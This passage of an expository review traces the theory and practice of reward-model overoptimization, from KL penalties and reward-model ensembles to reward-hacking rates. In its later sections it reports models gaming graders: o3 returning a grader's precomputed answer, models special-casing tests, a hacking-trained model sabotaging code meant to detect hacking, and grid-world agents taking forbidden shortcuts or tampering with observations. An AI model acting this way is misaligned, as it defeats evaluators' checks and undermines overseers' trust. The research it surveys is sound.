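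The two forms are hard to tell apart because, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) never departs from a straight line in log M by more than about 4% of its total rise. Aouad and colleagues would need far larger or far smaller datasets to separate them clearly. The fits also leave out p, which nobody measured. If p is one in a thousand, 600 comparisons give 2pM = 1.2, and log(1 + 2pM) isn't close to log M.

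A more basic difference between the model and the experiment is that the model treats the rewards of different answers as unrelated, as Marklund and colleagues' model does, so a comparison gives no information about any answer outside it. Aouad and colleagues tested their proxies on new answers to new prompts, where the theorem, taken literally, predicts no gain. The proxies improved because they had learned features that good answers share. Aouad and colleagues regard p as a rough stand-in for how well comparisons carry over between prompts. This is reasonable, but it means the theory doesn't derive the rate at which real reward models generalize.

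Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n sampling, and they tested the ideal result of reinforcement learning under a KL penalty by reweighting the answers they had already sampled. They did not train a language model against any of the proxies. Real training moves the model in small steps and can go wrong in ways that reweighting can't.

The theorem also doesn't explain overoptimization. In the construction that comes close to the limit, the proxy reward of each answer is its expected true reward given the comparisons. Expected proxy reward and expected true reward are then equal for every policy the developer could choose, so optimizing one always optimizes the other. This explains why true reward rises at first and why it has a ceiling that depends on the data, but true reward then stays level at the ceiling instead of falling. True reward can fall only if the reward model's scores differ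 from what its data imply, for example because it gives a confident score to an answer unlike any in the data.

### Predicting the gain before training

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, replace the upper limit with an exact formula. If a language model reaches its optimum under a KL penalty of strength λ, its gain in reward is λ times the sum of two KL divergences, one from the starting model to the final model and one in the opposite direction. The same gain is also a covariance under the starting model:

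gain = Cov(reward, w), where w = exp(proxy reward/λ) / average of exp(proxy reward/λ)

A developer can estimate this covariance before training by sampling answers from the starting model and scoring them. Repeating the calculation for different values of λ gives the highest reward achievable at each divergence.

For normally distributed rewards, the formula from Monteiro Paes and colleagues gives a gain of exactly σ√(2KL), the same as the limit Aouad and colleagues derived from the KL budget. Monteiro Paes and colleagues claim to have disproved the belief that reward grows with the square root of the KL divergence, but their formula includes that growth as a special case and shows how the curve changes when rewards are not normal.

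Tests of the formula used a 1-billion-parameter model for summarization and a 7-billion-parameter one for safety, with 10,000 answers per prompt. Best-of-n sampling came very close to the predicted frontier at every divergence. PPO and a related algorithm, GRPO, stayed well below it, despite an extensive search for good settings. A team using either algorithm could take the gap as a sign that its training gains less reward than it could at the same divergence. The estimate only covers divergences up to log 10,000, or about 9.2 nats, because reweighting 10,000 answers cannot represent a larger one.

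The experiments measure only how efficiently each method raises the proxy reward it optimizes. But the covariance formula also holds when its first reward is the true reward. Differentiating it shows that, as the penalty weakens, true reward starts to fall when the covariance between proxy and true reward turns negative among the model's current answers. A developer could in principle estimate that point in advance by having people judge a few thousand answers from the starting model. The estimate would be least reliable at high optimization pressure, where it matters most, because it would depend on the few answers with the highest scores.

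### Whether theory or measurement came first

The square-root law is hard to credit to either measurement or theory alone. Gao and colleagues had no theory that predicted their 2022 formulas. Aouad and colleagues trace the square root to a 2016 paper by Russo and Zou on the bias that arises when analysts choose which result to report after seeing the data. The relevant mathematics therefore predated OpenAI's experiments by six years, but it was developed for a different problem. According to Monteiro Paes and colleagues, Mroueh and Nitsure later proved that the square root is an upper limit for language models when rewards have sufficiently light tails.

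Experiments also came before theory for ensembles of reward models. Coste and colleagues showed that ensembles reduce overoptimization, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues later proved that averaging k reward models shrinks the gap between the result and the ideal at a rate of 1/√k. The theorem assumes that the models' errors cancel out on average, which is doubtful for Coste and colleagues' ensembles because all the models in them learned from the same comparisons.

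For occupancy penalties, the theory came before the experiments. Laidlaw and colleagues' theory implied that KL penalties on actions would fail in tasks where small changes accumulate, and the insulin and pandemic simulations matched this prediction. Aouad and colleagues likewise derived the dependence on √(log M) first and used it to guide their experiments. Each prediction appeared in the same paper as its test, so readers have to trust that the prediction came first, and other groups still need to repeat the tests.

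*Catastrophic Goodhart* also gave researchers a reason to measure something new, the tails of a reward model's scores. The measurements suggested that the paper's most alarming theorem did not apply to the models tested. None of these theories predicted in advance where the true reward of a real language model would start to fall. The closest thing to such a forecast is still Gao and colleagues' extrapolation of their best-of-n curve.

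## What developers and evaluators used

Developers commonly defend against a flawed reward by penalizing KL divergence, stopping training early, combining several reward models, collecting fresh comparisons and repairing faulty graders. Most of these practices appeared before the papers that classified Goodhart effects, measured them or proved theorems about them, which suggests that the papers did not lead to them.

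### A penalty that began with melodies

The KL penalty reached language models by way of music. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, trained a network to predict the next note of a melody, then improved it by reinforcement learning with rewards for following rules of music theory. They knew that such rules cover only part of what makes a melody pleasant, and wrote that hand-crafted rewards often "cannot be fully trusted". They therefore kept a fixed copy of the original network and trained the new one to maximize

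(average reward)/c − KL(new model‖original model)

where a larger c gives the reward less weight. Listeners found the resulting melodies more pleasing than the original network's.

Developers still use an objective of this form. Jaques and colleagues took it from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent earns reward while staying close to an earlier policy, and they cite work on it from 2007. So the mathematics came before the practice, but it covered how to find the best policy under a penalty, not how proxies fail. The reason for wanting a penalty came from experience with incomplete rewards, a year before Garrabrant published his four categories.

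Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used the penalty when training a version of GPT-2 with a reward model learned from human choices. They used it to keep the model's answers varied, to keep the model within the range where the reward model is valid, and to keep its text coherent when people judge only style. The second reason matches Garrabrant's remedy for extremal failure, but the paper cites nothing on Goodhart's law.

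Ziegler and colleagues also had a way to hold the divergence at a chosen level. Runs with the same penalty but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, so in some experiments they kept adjusting the penalty strength, b:

new b = b × (1 + 0.1e)

Here e is the fraction by which the divergence exceeds its target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2. If the target is 10 nats and the divergence is 11, e is 0.1 and the penalty rises by 1%. The target was 10 nats for cheerful text and 6 for vivid descriptions. Developers were setting KL budgets three years before Gao and colleagues published formulas that could help calculate one.

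In one training run, a coding error reversed the reward, while the penalty still kept the model close to natural language. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote only that. The penalty kept the text fluent but could not prevent the explicit content. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. They suggested that any labeller should be able to halt a run, as workers can on Toyota's production lines.

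Later accounts tend to date the practice too late. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) credits a 2019 paper by Jaques and others. Aouad and colleagues describe limiting divergence as a consensus recipe that emerged from research on overoptimization, but the oldest paper they cite on Goodhart's law is Manheim and Garrabrant's, from 2018. The 2022 measurements can't explain why developers kept the penalty, since Gao and colleagues found no measurable benefit from it and switched it off in their other experiments. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the penalty as typical because without it the model may exploit the reward model's errors, which is much the same reason given in 2019.

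### Stopping, combining and asking again

Researchers were already using early stopping by the 1990s to prevent overfitting, in which a network does well on its training examples at the expense of its performance on new ones. Gao and colleagues point out that overfitting can itself count as a case of Goodhart's law, with the score on a finite sample as the proxy.

For learned rewards, the evidence for stopping did come from measurement, specifically the human ratings that Stiennon and colleagues published in 2020. They also trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons to find out how size and data affect accuracy. The 2022 experiments tested how size and data affect resistance to optimization, which is more useful to know. A developer could use the formulas from those experiments to decide when to stop, but their clearest reuse is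 in research. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* fitted one of them to training results but did not use it to decide when to end training.

PPO has a built-in limit on how far each update moves the model from its recent version. Its designers introduced this limit in 2017 to keep training stable. Gao and colleagues noticed that it seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, but did not know why.

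Ensembles of reward models also go back to 2017. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), people chose the better behaviour from pairs of one- or two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. The researchers usually trained three reward predictors, each on a different random resample of the comparisons, and averaged their scores. They also asked people about the pairs on which the predictors disagreed most, although this made results worse on some tasks. They adopted the ensemble because early trials had gone well, not because of any account of how proxies fail. Coste and colleagues later tested more cautious ways of combining the scores.

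The same paper gives good evidence for collecting fresh preferences during training. When the researchers used only comparisons from the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. As the agent improved, it reached situations that the early comparisons did not cover, where the predictor captured only part of the true reward.

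This was a measurement in a broad sense, a controlled comparison scored by the game's own points, and it supported the use of fresh data five years before the fitted curves. In many runs, Christiano and colleagues also used a forerunner of the gold reward, replacing the people with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true score. Gao and colleagues credit the use of fresh data to a 2022 paper by Bai and others, but the practice is clearly older. It may also predate 2017, since Christiano and colleagues say they follow the same basic approach as work from 2012 and 2014.

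Ziegler and colleagues retrained their reward model on fresh data 19 times during each run. For summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the resulting model 64% of the time over one trained only on early comparisons (the paper's introduction gives 71%). On the simpler style tasks, fresh data made no difference. Collecting data during training was also hard to manage, because a bug in any part of the system broke the whole run, and they often discovered poor labelling only after training had ended. They recommended collecting comparisons in batches instead, an arrangement that Gao and colleagues later analysed with their formula for repeated rounds.

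New comparisons cannot correct a mistake that the labellers keep making. Ziegler and colleagues' best summarizer copied whole sentences from the original 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of cases for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were checking for copying because it is a quick sign of accuracy. If so, more labels from the same people would have rewarded more copying. The researchers found this problem, which the 2022 experiments leave out, by reading the model's summaries.

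### Repairing graders and counting hacks

Repairing faulty graders probably has no single origin, because anyone who notices an exploit can try to fix the flaw behind it. The computer artist Karl Sims warned in *Evolving Virtual Creatures* (1994) that simulated creatures would evolve to exploit any bug in the simulation's physics, and remarked that this was an amusing way to debug it.

Graders matter more now that developers train models on mathematics and programming problems, where a program can check the answer, often with no learned reward model. Wang and colleagues point out that such checkers are objective but narrow. If a checker tests only the final answer, a lucky guess with invented reasoning earns the same reward as a sound derivation.

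Wang and colleagues classify hacks by whether the model exploits surface features (such as length), the lack of any check on its reasoning, a judge's biases, or the tests, tools and logs around the task. These classes are arguably more useful for repairs than Garrabrant's, because each corresponds to a component that a developer can change. But they date from 2026, by which time developers had been repairing graders for years.

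On checkable tasks, researchers usually report hacking as a rate, the share of attempts in which the model cheats. The rate is closely related to what Gao and colleagues measured. Suppose that a grader accepts every correct program and also some incorrect ones. Then

share that pass − share that are correct = share that pass without being correct

The left side is the gap between proxy and true reward. In Beigi and colleagues' programming experiment, 86% of the final programs passed and 12% were correct, so about 74% passed without being correct. A rate like this measures the same gap as the 2022 experiments, but at only one level of optimization, so it doesn't show the curve.

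METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, reported such rates in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025). OpenAI's o3 hacked in 30.4% of attempts at one set of AI research tasks, but only 0.7% of attempts at a broader set of mostly software tasks. A likely reason is that the model could read the scoring code in the research tasks. When METR asked it to write a faster program, for example, o3 found the correct answer the grader had already computed and returned it. Gao and colleagues had expected this kind of manipulation only from models stronger than theirs.

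Anthropic studied the consequences of reward hacking in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). Its researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's production training that they knew could be cheated. Once the model had learned to hack, it also behaved worse in unrelated tests. When the researchers asked it to help with code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. One remedy was to tell the model during training that hacking was acceptable. It still hacked, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared.

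System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, also include counts of hacks. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) reported that the two models wrote special-case code to pass tests 67% and 69% less often, respectively, than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on average. Some of the tests were impossible to pass honestly.

None of these three reports uses the 2022 formulas. METR tests finished models from outside, without the starting model's probabilities, which are needed to compute KL divergence. Developers have those probabilities, but on checkable tasks they often have no reward model whose size or data they could vary. The formulas are also meant for a different problem, which is working out how long to train before the model finds a loophole. If a grader accepts an answer copied from its own memory, it is better to close that loophole.

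### When cheating distorts the measurement

Cheating can also make an evaluation's result uncertain. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

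This choice can greatly change a model's measured success rate. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks of the same length, solves 40 honestly, cheats on 30 and fails the other 30. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluator leaves those attempts out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Tasks of this length are beyond the model's time horizon under the first rule and within it under the other two. The evaluator can't tell from any of these rates how many of the 30 tasks the model could have solved honestly. Leaving them out would be fair only if they were about as hard for the model as the rest, but it may cheat mainly on tasks it can't solve.

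An evaluator with access to the true reward can still misread the gap between it and the proxy. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) adapted a set of small grid worlds from 2017 so that language models could act in them through text. Each world has an observed reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden reward, which reflects what the designer wanted. The researchers didn't tell the models the goal.

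| World and model | Observed reward | Hidden reward | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor, GPT-5-mini | 28.1 | 13.4 | Took a forbidden short cut |
| Tomato Watering, GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 | Probably interfered with its own observations |
| Boat Race, GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 | Stepped back and forth over one rewarded tile |
| Safe Interruptibility, Qwen3-235B-Thinking | −1.6 | 41.3 | Walked onto the tile that shuts it down |

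In the first two worlds, the hacking came with a large gap between observed and hidden reward. In Boat Race, the model repeated an obvious exploit instead of going round the track, but its average observed reward was lower than its hidden reward, so the gap alone would suggest nothing was wrong. In Safe Interruptibility, the model's hidden reward was excellent because it had mistaken the shutdown tile for an object to collect. Çağatan and Zhao found both problems by reading what the models did at each step.

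The missing goal explains only part of the poor performance. When Çağatan and Zhao told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps in Boat Race, its hidden reward rose from −9.1 to 22.0. Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned 48.4 without that instruction. They also trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the observed reward. Training raised that reward but not the hidden one, because the models settled on a rewarding behavior before finding a safer one. The paper cites the 2022 curves only as background.

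### A diagnostic modelled on the 2022 curves

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) came closer to using the curves. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded it only for citing cases, using legal jargon and writing at length. Its accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50% to 7%. Most of the fall came from missing answers, as the share of responses with a usable answer dropped from 90% to 11%.

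To track the failure they defined a "regret gap", which they describe as being in the spirit of Gao and colleagues:

regret gap = (gain in proxy reward) − a × (gain in true reward)

The true reward is 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. The constant a converts true reward into units of proxy reward. Sahoo and Shenk estimate it from the first tenth of training, during which they assume the two rewards still move together. If a were 2, a proxy gain of 1.5 and a true gain of 0.2 would leave a gap of 1.5 − 2 × 0.2 = 1.1. Their run ended with a gap of about 1.1, so by this measure the model had gained that much proxy reward without a matching gain in true reward.

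The assumption behind *a* looks wrong for this run. At steps 15, 30 and 45 of 476, accuracy on a smaller test set was 50%, 44% and 33%, while the proxy reward rose. The two rewards had apparently diverged in the first tenth of training, the period that was supposed to show how they move together. A developer would do better to estimate *a* from a run with a trustworthy reward.

The regret gap doesn't use KL divergence or either of the 2022 formulas. Sahoo and Shenk say that their three early checkpoints were too few to fit a curve, but the units would also have been a problem. They report a divergence of only 0.00725 nats at step 45, which is probably an average per token. If it were the divergence for whole answers, Pinsker's inequality would limit the change in accuracy to about six percentage points, far less than the fall they measured, though some of that fall may be chance because the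 test set had only 84 questions. If the figure is per token, it comes to roughly 1 nat per answer, at about 136 tokens an answer, and putting the reported number into a 2022 formula would make d about 12 times too small.

Sahoo and Shenk also designed a score to detect text that merely looks lawyerly. It rose from 0.84 to 0.98 during training, then stayed so near its maximum for almost all responses that it could no longer separate good answers from bad. The score depended almost entirely on length, which the reward also encouraged. They conclude that a diagnostic should not share features with the reward it monitors. A separate check on citation format did no better. All 12 case names it extracted after training passed, including five mentions of "Boxx v. Long", which the researchers suspect the model had memorized.

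The paper also includes a theorem that never answering is an optimal response to such a reward. Its main assumption is that including an answer doesn't affect the citations, jargon or length of a response. Under that assumption, a model that answers can earn the same reward as one that doesn't, so the theorem does not show that training would favour never answering. The training logs suggest a simpler explanation for the missing answers. The reward kept rising with length beyond the 256-token limit on responses, and the required answer came last, so it may just have been cut off. Two of the proposed repairs, putting the answer first and capping the reward for length, follow from the logs without the theorem or the regret gap.

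Fixing one known flaw does not always prevent overoptimization. In a study of direct alignment algorithms, correcting for length during training changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, but the models still overoptimized, perhaps even more than without the correction.

### Commercial demand as another explanation

If developers rarely use the formulas, timing could explain the success of the 2022 paper. Gao and colleagues released it that October, about six weeks before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Companies then rushed to train chatbots on human feedback, and many more people ran into overoptimization in their own work and needed a name for it and a paper to cite. If this explanation is right, almost any clear description of the problem published at that time would have lasted.

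Recent papers' citations of the work fit this explanation. Sahoo and Shenk cite it for the general pattern of a rise and a fall, and Çağatan and Zhao for the general problem of exploited reward models. Neither citation depends on α, β or the square root of KL divergence. All five practices are older than the work, so they would have existed without it.

Demand began before ChatGPT, since OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had all published work on training assistants with human feedback by the time the curves appeared. But demand does not explain why people chose this paper. Stiennon and colleagues had already shown the decline with human judges, which is arguably better evidence, and their paper was well known when demand arose. Yet Sahoo and Shenk credit Gao and colleagues with showing the rise and fall. People may have chosen the paper for its formulas, but they may also have chosen it because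 it was entirely about the effect and named it in the title, while Stiennon and colleagues gave the effect part of a section.

Comparing citations could help separate these explanations. Skalse and colleagues released their theorem on hackable rewards in September 2022, a month before the curves, so both papers appeared during the same surge in demand. One could sample later papers that cite each and count how many use the theorem or the formulas and how many only borrow a term. Wang and colleagues, for instance, cite Skalse and colleagues for the idea that optimizing an imperfect proxy lowers the true reward, which is looser than the definition in the theorem. If most citations of both papers are like this, demand for vocabulary would explain more than either the proof or the measurements.

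In early 2022, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt measured sudden failures of proxy rewards in simulated environments, a subject with little commercial value. If later researchers on simulated agents kept using those measurements, then measurement can make a concept last without a boom in chatbots. The move to checkable tasks offers the opposite comparison, because commercial demand stayed high while developers often stopped using a learned reward model. People still use the idea of reward hacking for these tasks, but they have so far not applied the formulas to them.

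The most direct evidence would come from developers' records. Two teams under similar commercial pressure, one with fitted curves for its reward model and one without, could log each decision about when to stop optimizing, how strong a penalty to use and how many comparisons to buy. If both teams made the same decisions, the curves would have been useful mainly for explaining what developers already did.
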